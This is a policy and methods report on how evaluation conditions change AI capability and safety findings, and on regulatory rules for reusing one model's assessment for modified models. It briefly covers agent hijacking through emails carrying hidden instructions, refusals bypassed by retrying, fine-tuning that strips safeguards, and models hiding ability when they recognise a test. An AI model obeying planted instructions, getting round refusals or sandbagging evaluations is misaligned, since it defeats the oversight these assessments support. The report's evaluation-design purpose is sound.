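The same weights can score differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results in which only the harness changed. The closed model Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in its developer's harness than in a general one. Claude Opus 4.5's scores differed by 9.5 points between two harnesses. Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the comparisons do not show which component caused the difference.

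Open-weight models show the same effect. *AgencyBench* (2026) ran several models on 10 scenarios in three harnesses. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, both open-weight, scored 10.6% and 8.6% higher in Anthropic's harness than in the benchmark's own. *AgencyBench* suggests that their developers may have trained them to suit Anthropic's harness. A tester who used only the benchmark's harness would have underestimated both models.

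Some of these differences may be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three closed models on the same 15 customer-service tasks in four harnesses. GPT-4o's score varied by up to four tasks (0.267), but chance alone could change a score by about two tasks.

The choice of harness can also change which model looks more dangerous, and therefore how much risk a release seems to add. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agreed when ranking the same models. Agreement was 0.852 for a benchmark about reproducing scientific results but only 0.151 for one about using websites, although the second estimate was very uncertain. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a more reassuring study of 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which model rankings stayed stable even though exact scores were hard to predict in a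 new harness. A finding that Heron, the invented model, is weaker than its rivals is therefore more likely to hold in a new harness than Heron's exact score, though perhaps not for every kind of task.

New tools can create dangers that the original test did not cover. Once an AI agent can read email, an attacker can send it a message with hidden instructions, a technique called agent hijacking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and documents, and none of the publicly available attacks it tried succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US models. A hospital that connected GLM-5.2 to patient records would need its own test, because CAISI's workspace had no such records and an attacker might work much harder to get them.

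Harnesses can affect safety scores as well. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models on their own and inside several harnesses, and found that the effect depended on the benchmark. A company that changes its harness therefore cannot assume that an earlier safety score still holds, or predict whether it will rise or fall.

### Computing spent on each task

Testers limit how many tokens a model can use, partly to control costs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised these limits. On its private hacking tasks, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and software that let them keep track of more of their earlier work. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by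 roughly the same number of percentage points. The average attempt still cost only about $10.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of a larger token budget by the length of the tasks a model can complete. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it had the same chance on tasks of about four hours. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If UK AISI and CAISI had given Kimi K3 only 10 million tokens per attempt, they would probably have reported that it could not complete the attack.

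Comparisons between models can depend less on the token budget. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models of similar ability at a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The matches stayed the same when it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks.

The benefit of more inference compute also depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six closed models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They used the same basic harness for all of them and gave each model ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right. The table shows the models' average improvement when the compute budget rose above the level testers usually allow.

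| Benchmark | Usual maximum tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

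The gains in programming may be small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, the models barely improved even with 625 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or testing an exploit. A model giving medical advice usually cannot check whether it was right. McFadyen and colleagues caution that another harness might still produce larger gains on HealthBench.

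A finding about hacking is therefore more likely to change with the budget than one about medical advice. Newer models also tend to gain more from a larger budget, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

### Repeated attempts

Someone who uses a model can also run it many times. Suppose Heron has a 2% chance of breaking into a particular network on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. A tester who tried once would see a failure 98% of the time and might report that Heron could not break in. That finding would not cover a deployment that allows 100 attempts.

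Repeated attempts can also narrow the gap between models. The most capable closed model cited by UK AISI and CAISI completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it in one of ten. If these are the true rates, the closed model has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, and K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance.

Cheaper models allow more attempts for the same money. At the prices AISI quoted for a full run on the network, $1,000 would buy about 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 and 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Irregular therefore recommends reporting the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each of Heron's attempts costs $10 and 2% succeed, the average cost per success is $500.

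The 87% figure depends on three assumptions. The first is that the attempts are independent. If Heron keeps making the same mistake, 100 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. They would count as ten under the formula OpenAI used for gpt-oss, with *α* at 0.5, and the chance of success would fall to 18%.

Second, someone has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A hacker can easily tell when an exploit works, but a novice with 100 laboratory protocols, only two of which work, would have to test them or pick one at random with a 2% chance of success. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much recognition matters by letting models submit many answers to each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they did not.

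Even the lower figure may overstate what a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of the submitted answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The third assumption is that a failed attempt costs the attacker only money. On a live network, it may also alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of permanently locking the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before being locked out is at most 2 in 7, or about 29%, no matter how many attempts the attacker can pay for.

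Repeated attempts can also get past refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied when the testers tried the same tasks a few more times.

### Users and languages

Most of these experiments test what a model can do alone, so they don't show how much it helps a person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI noted that human guidance could improve the models' results but did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

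A model's failure on its own doesn't show that an expert using it would fail, because the expert could notice that the model is stuck and suggest another approach. A beginner might get less out of the model than its test score suggests, because they may not know what to ask, which answer to trust or how to carry out the advice.

The difference matters for harmless uses too. HealthBench scores a model's answers against criteria written by doctors. A good score is evidence that the model can give good advice, but a patient may leave out an important symptom or misunderstand the reply. A hospital that wants to know whether Heron improves its nurses' decisions needs to compare nurses who use it with nurses who don't.

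A model may know less and refuse fewer harmful requests in a language that rarely appears in its training data. A test in English alone is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would refuse a request in Swahili. Thinking Machines tested Inkling in 17 languages. An average across languages would also understate the risk, because an attacker can translate a request into several languages and use the best answer.

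### Safeguards added by the host

Two companies can host identical weights but filter requests differently, and one host can treat its users differently. OpenAI says that it monitors high-risk users more closely and that its closed model Astra refuses a broader range of potentially risky cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. A test from an ordinary account would not show how the service responds to those accounts.

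CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It warned that tests of the model on a service run by Z.ai or another company might give different results, especially for safeguards. CAISI's findings are therefore useful to someone who plans to run GLM-5.2 privately, but a hospital that buys access from a host also needs to know which filters the host uses and whether the host might change them.

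The host's filters matter less to a finding about ability, because Heron has the same knowledge behind a filter.

### The setting

A test network may differ from a real one in ways that make an attack easier or harder. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to alarms. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work properly in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start.

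These conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-staffed company. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI agents on several simulated networks and found that the agents left warning signals when they faced active defences, so an attentive security team might have caught them.

But many real networks are weaker than Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this point when the results came out. Real systems also contain old software, forgotten accounts and staff who make mistakes. AISI has evidence that the skills it tests can work outside a simulation. In a real cloud computing system, a model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, using less than £150 worth of tokens.

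Attacking a power company's systems may require different skills from attacking an office network. AISI tested the closed model Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, and the model could not complete the attack. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the test was little evidence of its ability to attack the industrial equipment. An attacker who already had access to that equipment could skip the part where the model failed. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, but this does not show what the first version could have done with better access.

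The setting also determines how much harm a successful attack causes. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell calls energy, water, transport and healthcare "particularly consequential targets" because attacks on them disrupt essential services. He adds that older operational systems may be difficult to patch. An attack on a hospital or a power company could therefore be more likely to succeed and more harmful than the same attack on an office.

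### From capability to risk

To estimate risk from a capability finding, an assessor also needs to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often something will stop them, and how much damage they will do if they succeed.

Suppose Heron can complete a certain attack on 20% of the undefended networks it targets, and people attempt 100 such attacks a year. The table shows three invented deployments of the same weights.

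| Deployment and target | Attempts the host does not block | Attacks that would work without defenders | Attacks that succeed | Loss from each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service, used against offices | 10 | 2 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Private copies, used against offices | 100 | 20 | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Private copies, used against hospitals with few security staff | 100 | 20 | 18 | $5 million | $90 million |

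In this example, defenders stop half of the otherwise successful attacks on offices but only a tenth of those on hospitals. Heron's ability is the same in every row, yet the expected loss in the last row is 90 times that in the first. To find the risk that Heron adds, the assessor would also have to subtract the losses the same attackers would cause without it.

Tse and colleagues also argue, without giving numbers, that a change in where and how people use a model can significantly alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same. They add that this is especially hard to assess for open-weight models because users can run them in many places and nobody has a complete record of where.

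The Zero Energy result is a recent example. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. This is strong evidence of ability under those conditions, but AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI also said that a real attacker would have to get into the network and avoid or outpace anyone defending it.

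If a developer published weights with the same abilities, attackers would no longer face the host's safeguards, but the other two obstacles would remain. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models with similar cyber abilities to appear during 2027. Haigh also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Such an analysis may have described a hospital's own systems correctly, but attackers now have more capable models.

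### When a stronger test covers a weaker deployment

The same experiments also support the reassuring finding that if Heron fails a test with generous tools, computing and expert help, it will probably fail with less of each. A developer should therefore not have to repeat the test for every smaller deployment.

Suppose security experts give Heron 200 attempts to break into a company network. Heron has a command line, web access and 50 million tokens for each attempt, and the experts can step in when it gets stuck. All 200 attempts fail. A company with a similar network then gives Heron to its staff as a writing assistant, with no command line and a limit of 2 million tokens per task. An employee who used this assistant to attack the network would have a much lower chance of succeeding than the experts did.

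The 200 failures also put a rough limit on that chance. If the experts' true success rate had been 1.5%, they would have failed 200 times in a row only about 5% of the time. At that rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. The employee's chance should be lower, because each attempt has fewer resources. But if the company allowed thousands of attempts, the test would be much less reassuring.

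The earlier finding can reasonably cover the new deployment under these conditions:

- **The model and the task are the same.** The company uses the tested weights, and its network has no weakness that the test network lacked.
- **The deployment gives the user nothing extra.** Passwords, internal documents or a specialised hacking tool could matter more than a large token budget.
- **The limits actually hold.** An employee must not be able to open several accounts, connect the assistant to another harness or copy the weights.
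- **The harness suited the model.** A long list of tools is no help if the model cannot use them properly.
- **More computing had stopped helping.** If Heron was still getting further with each increase in the budget, the testers had not found its limit.
- **The model was trying.** A model that recognises a test may hide an ability that it would use in a real deployment.

The fifth condition matters most when testers want to make a general claim about the model's ability. If the company only wants to cover a deployment with a smaller budget, a test can be enough even if Heron's performance was still improving when the test ended, as long as Heron also failed at every smaller budget along the way. Testers should check those results because, as McFadyen and colleagues note, working longer sometimes makes a model perform worse.

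The argument is weaker for accidents. Suppose Heron makes few dangerous mistakes about medicines when it can search a medical database and a pharmacist checks its answers. If a hospital removes the database and gives Heron directly to patients, the deployment is less capable but probably more dangerous. The earlier test would be reassuring about deliberate misuse, because a less capable deployment gives less help to someone who intends harm, but not about errors that the database and the pharmacist used to prevent.

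A company that runs Heron on its own servers can enforce limits on its staff, but the developer cannot enforce them on everyone who downloads the weights. For a public release, testers therefore need at least the resources of the best-equipped attacker the finding is supposed to cover. A test with 200 attempts of 50 million tokens each may be enough for a finding about amateur criminals, but a government hacking unit could use far more.

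## When do rules let one model's assessment serve for another?

After testing Heron, its developer may want to publish a smaller version, an updated version and one trained for hospitals. Repeating every test on all three would be expensive and might reveal little. But if the developer skipped the tests, it could miss a dangerous change and publish weights it cannot take back.

Governments and AI companies have begun to write rules for when one model's assessment can serve for another. Some rules are based on how much computing went into a change. Others are based on a comparison between the new model and one that testers have already assessed, or on a list of changes that call for new tests. US regulators have used similar comparisons for decades with medical devices and genetically engineered plants.

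### The EU's one-third line

The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) took the view that they do so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), its capabilities or its systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

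The Commission chose a fraction because the computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Training a model ten times as large on the same data therefore takes about ten times as much computing. A single fixed limit would have affected companies that modify large models much sooner than those that modify small ones.

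The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to involve a lot of new data and to change the risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. The new provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes the modified one does too, so the new provider must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

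The threshold applies only to outsiders. If Heron's own developer keeps training it, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much computing the developer uses. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must keep the risk assessment up to date throughout.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that fine-tune a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission first published them. This may be an error, but a company close to qualifying as a provider should check for a revised version.

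Composer 2 may be one of the exceptions. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote in March 2026 that its base, Kimi K2.5, accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the model. If the Commission counted computing the same way, it would find that Cursor used about three times as much as the original training, or about nine times the EU's limit.

### The US exemption for derivatives

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Mondaq, the rule exempted a closed model built from published weights if the additional training used no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

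The exemption makes sense as a judgement about marginal risk. Foreign buyers could already download the original model, so a private version with a little extra training would give them only slightly more. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the largest open one. Neither provision required anyone to test how the extra training had changed the model.

The exemption never had any practical effect because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The department's November 2026 rule against remote access to chips formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but the new rule had not taken effect by 18 November.

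### A worked example

Suppose Heron's weights are public and its training took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The US exemption would have applied up to the rule's fixed limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because that is more than ten per cent of Heron's training, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

| What another company does to Heron | Extra operations | Share of original training | Above the EU line? | Above the US exemption? |
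|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains it to stop refusing harmful requests | 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.017% | No | No |
| Specialises it in medicine | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 13% | No | No |
| Trains it at length on software code | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25% | No | Yes |
| Trains it on a very large new data set | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 42% | Yes | Yes |

None of these models would have needed a US export licence, because even the last took only 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. The exemption mattered only for derivatives that reached 10<sup>26</sup>.

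The EU result can also depend on what the modifying company knows. If Heron is a model with systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing was used to train it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The company that specialised Heron in medicine would then become a provider, even though its work was the same, only because Heron's developer had not published the figure.

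### Is computing a good measure of changed risk?

The main problem appears in the first row of the table, where the company that removes Heron's refusals makes the most dangerous change of the four with 2,000 times less computing than the EU line allows. Earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards. Editing the weights directly, merging two models or connecting a model to new tools may involve no training.

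A compute threshold can also overstate how much a model has changed. A publisher that spent 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations training Heron to translate novels would cross the threshold even if Heron became no better at hacking. A criminal who trained Heron on a small collection of exploits would not cross it.

Several small modifications can also add up. Suppose three companies each add 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to the previous company's version of Heron. Together they nearly double the computing used to train the model, but none of them exceeds the threshold.

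Still, a company can estimate how much computing training will use before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure against records without expertise in biology or hacking. An assessment of capabilities is closer to what the regulator cares about, but a company would already have to test a model to learn whether the rules require testing.

The EU line is easier to defend as a rule about who is responsible for a modification than as evidence that a risk finding still holds. Responsibility for modifications below the line stays with the original provider. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, tells developers of models with systemic risk to test whether their safeguards withstand fine-tuning. It also tells them to put as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as the relevant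 attackers could. If Heron's developer did this well, its assessment already covers the cheap fine-tune that removes the refusals.

This arrangement fails if the original developer did not run a worst-case test or if its model was not subject to the systemic-risk duties. It also leaves the hospital that uses the medical version without a new test for accidents, such as wrong advice about doses.

The threshold for systemic risk has a related weakness. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They recommended that the Commission explore thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities.

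### Reference models in the EU Code

A different test in the Code lets developers rely on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Samwald and colleagues apply this test to each systemic risk separately, so a new version of Heron might pass for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

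- It has gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without this.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For someone else's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
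- The developer has no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore a small increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
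- The developer knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not need to repeat the whole assessment for Sonnet. The example works well because one company made all three models and Opus is the most capable.

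If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to arrange independent outside evaluations, give evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-month update. But it must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

The exemption from outside evaluation is the most worrying of these. The developer chooses the reference model and runs the benchmarks, and it no longer has to invite outside evaluators, who are the most likely to find a mistake in the comparison. The AI Office may examine such decisions closely. In August 2026 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists independent external evaluations among the subjects.

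### How equal do the scores have to be?

An imprecise benchmark can make two models look equal when one is better. Suppose Heron and its successor each answer a different set of 100 questions and score about 80%. The uncertainty in the difference between their scores is roughly 11 percentage points in either direction, so a successor that was truly 8 points better could appear no better. The developers would need about 3,000 questions per model to reduce the uncertainty to 2 points, although fewer would do if both models answered the same questions.

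A finding of "no significant difference" should not be enough to show that a new model is similarly safe. The Code requires a negligible margin of error, which seems to rule out small, noisy tests. It also calls for developers to leave a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

Even precise scores can hide important differences between models. Two models might have the same score on multiple-choice questions about hacking, while only one of them can follow a plan through a 32-step attack. If the developer knows about this difference, the last condition rules out the comparison. But a developer that has run only lightweight tests may not know about the difference.

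### Open weights and closed reference models

The Code has no separate reference-model test for open weights, but it lists a model's release strategy and the ease of removing its safeguards among the possible sources of risk. A hosted model is therefore a poor reference for an otherwise identical model with public weights. The two would get the same benchmark scores, but the assessment of the hosted one may have relied on filters and monitoring that no longer apply once the weights are public.

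According to the glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, such comparisons use a single version of each model, so Heron's developer could not combine one version's low hacking score with another's strong refusals. For an open release, the most useful comparison would be between the two models after testers had removed their safeguards.

Relying on another company's open model is harder. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but a competitor may not be able to get all the information the Code requires from the weights alone, such as the results of Moonshot's own testing. A developer that built on K3 would need Moonshot's cooperation or a thorough assessment of its own.

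A reference model can also lose its status, for example if testers discover that it is more dangerous than they had thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, the developer can add filters to a hosted model, but people can keep downloading an open one.

The rule for old models seems weaker still, since it allows a reference model that nobody fully assessed. The damage is probably limited, because a leading model published in December 2026 will usually score higher than anything from before July 2025 and so fail the comparison.

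### California's rule on modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law's definition of deployment is broad enough to include giving other people the weights.

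The law requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has been substantially modified and needs a new report, but it does not define a substantial modification. A developer could set a computing threshold, a capability threshold or a list of changes. This lets developers adapt their rules as the technology changes, but it also lets them decide when they must write a new report.

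California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. Heron is below this threshold, and someone would have to add more than 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, two thirds of its original training, to exceed it. The law would therefore not require a report on any of the four modified models in the worked example.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

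OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds, unless an existing safeguards report covers the risks. Examples include new frontier models, and incremental updates or distilled models that turn out to be much more capable than expected. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, also counts if the old reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

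This is a sensible rule for open weights, because the same model can need a new assessment when the company gives up control of it. Its weakness is the word "unexpectedly" in the part about small updates. OpenAI has to test an update to discover an unexpected increase, so the policy works only if the company runs at least a quick check on every update.

Anthropic used a numerical rule until early 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing. The policy also required a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

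Both parts of that rule prevented small changes from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, not with its immediate predecessor. The six-month limit also covered cases where the weights had stayed the same but people had learned to get more capability from them.

Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, relies instead on risk reports every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion of how the model affects the most recent report. This suits a company with several related models, because one report can cover all of them. It would suit an open release less well, because a report three months after the weights were published could not change the decision to release them.

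### Changes that call for a new test

Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to set re-test triggers, which are changes that oblige the developer to repeat the tests of whatever they affect. They list material changes in the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools and agent capabilities, and form of release.

The Code also has triggers. A developer must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. The table compares the two lists of triggers with the EU's one-third threshold for outside modifiers.

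| Change | Tse and colleagues | Samwald and colleagues | One-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data | Yes, if material | Yes, if it materially changes the model | Only if very large |
| New tools | Yes, if material | Yes, if material | No |
| More computing for each task | Not listed | Yes, if material | No |
| A hosted model's weights become public | Yes | Probably, as a change in how people can use it | No |
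| A serious incident involving a similar model | Not listed | Yes | No |
| A much better way to test models | Not listed | Yes | No |

The last two rows matter for unchanged weights. If researchers found a better way to test for hacking ability, an old finding about Heron could become unreliable, along with the findings about every model assessed against Heron.

Under the Code, developers should also write down in advance the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their argument. For Heron, one such condition might be that someone publishes a harness that doubles the model's score on long cyberattacks. A hospital or regulator could then check for that event without reconstructing the whole argument. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must complete that assessment before making the change available.

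Triggers detect far more of the relevant changes than a computing threshold, but they depend on judgement. Neither list gives a number for a "material" change, so a company under pressure to release a product may decide that its change is not material. Both lists are also voluntary and mainly address the original developer, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes Heron at home will probably never read either.

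A regulator could combine the two approaches. It would always require a new assessment after a large amount of additional computing, which is easy to check and often changes a model's abilities. Below that amount, it would still require tests of the affected risks if the model's refusals, tools or release mode changed.

### The argument against needless tests

Some repeated tests would not be worth the time they take. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. A team that spent 20 business days on each of GLM-5.3's 37 compressed versions would need 740 business days, about three years of work, and by then few people would still be using the model.

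EU law offers a way to think about this question because it requires any measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, as Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. A measure is suitable if it is effective enough to serve a legitimate aim, necessary if nothing less restrictive would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

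Mougán and colleagues' three conditions fit the problem of repeated tests well, though their paper does not discuss it directly. Suppose someone compresses Heron to 8 bits. A new laboratory trial with 100 novices would probably fail the necessity condition, because a few hundred automated questions could show whether the copy's knowledge or refusals had changed. If either had changed, the larger trial might become necessary.

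The balance is different when Heron's developer publishes the weights of a more capable successor. A mistake would be permanent and could affect people everywhere, so even an expensive test might be proportionate. The decision to test also has to account for what users lose during a delay, such as a security fix that a hospital is waiting for.

The principle of proportionality sets no numerical threshold. Mougán and colleagues point out that regulators have no established method for judging when it is proportionate to require an evaluation, so they could demand too much or too little. The Code adopts the principle in general terms. It says developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate, and leaves it to developers to show that an old assessment still applies.

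### Medical devices cleared by comparison

Since 1976, a US procedure known as 510(k) has let companies sell a new medical device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety.

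The procedure avoids much unnecessary testing. For example, a manufacturer that makes a slightly longer surgical needle does not have to run a clinical trial to show that the needle works. The procedure remains the usual route to the US market for moderate-risk devices.

The main weakness of the 510(k) process is that a predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant through 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy did not have to test the implant in a clinical trial before selling it. The company recalled its ASR hip implants in 2010, after data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

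Each comparison in such a chain can look reasonable even when the last device differs greatly from the first. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, concluded that 510(k) generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective. The Institute recommended replacing the procedure, but Congress and the FDA have kept it.

A new device can also inherit the faults of its predicate. The law excludes predicates that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to violate certain rules, but a company's voluntary recall does not automatically exclude a device from serving as a predicate. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined devices that had been subject to the most serious class of recall. Of those with identifiable predicates, 44% had relied on a predicate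 with such a recall. Devices that relied on these predicates were about six times as likely as comparable devices to have a serious recall of their own.

The EU Code seems to avoid the worst of this. Apart from the old models, a reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a developer should not be able to justify Heron 4 by comparing it with Heron 3 if Heron 3 was justified only by comparison with Heron 2. The Code also requires action when a reference model loses its status, while a device usually stays on the market after its predicate has failed.

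US device law also covers modifications. A manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. Since 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. For example, a company that makes AI software for reading X-rays can describe how it will retrain the software and what tests each version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the company needs no new clearance for versions that pass.

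This works because the manufacturer controls the changes. A surgeon cannot turn a hip implant into a different device and send copies to thousands of other surgeons, but someone who downloads Heron can modify it and share copies widely without having agreed to the developer's plan. Intended use is also a poor guide to the risk of open weights, since the developer may intend Heron for office work while a criminal uses it for hacking.

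Medical devices are also easier to monitor and withdraw than open-weight models. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, hospitals know which patients have an implant, and a recall can stop further sales. The procedure still let dangerous devices through, so a comparison system for open weights would need stricter standards before release.

### Genetically engineered plants

The US Department of Agriculture regulates some genetically engineered plants because they might harm other plants. If the department decides, at a developer's request, that a plant is unlikely to pose this risk, the plant gets non-regulated status. Any developer can then ask the department to extend that decision to a similar plant. The regulations call the plant already reviewed the "antecedent organism", and its role is much like that of a reference model.

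Okanagan Specialty Fruits, a Canadian company, used this procedure for apples. In 2015 the department gave non-regulated status to its Golden Delicious and Granny Smith apples, which the company had engineered not to brown when cut. In 2016 the department extended the decision to a Fuji apple with the same trait. The company had made the same kind of change to a familiar crop, so the department had already answered most of the questions about the Fuji in its earlier review.

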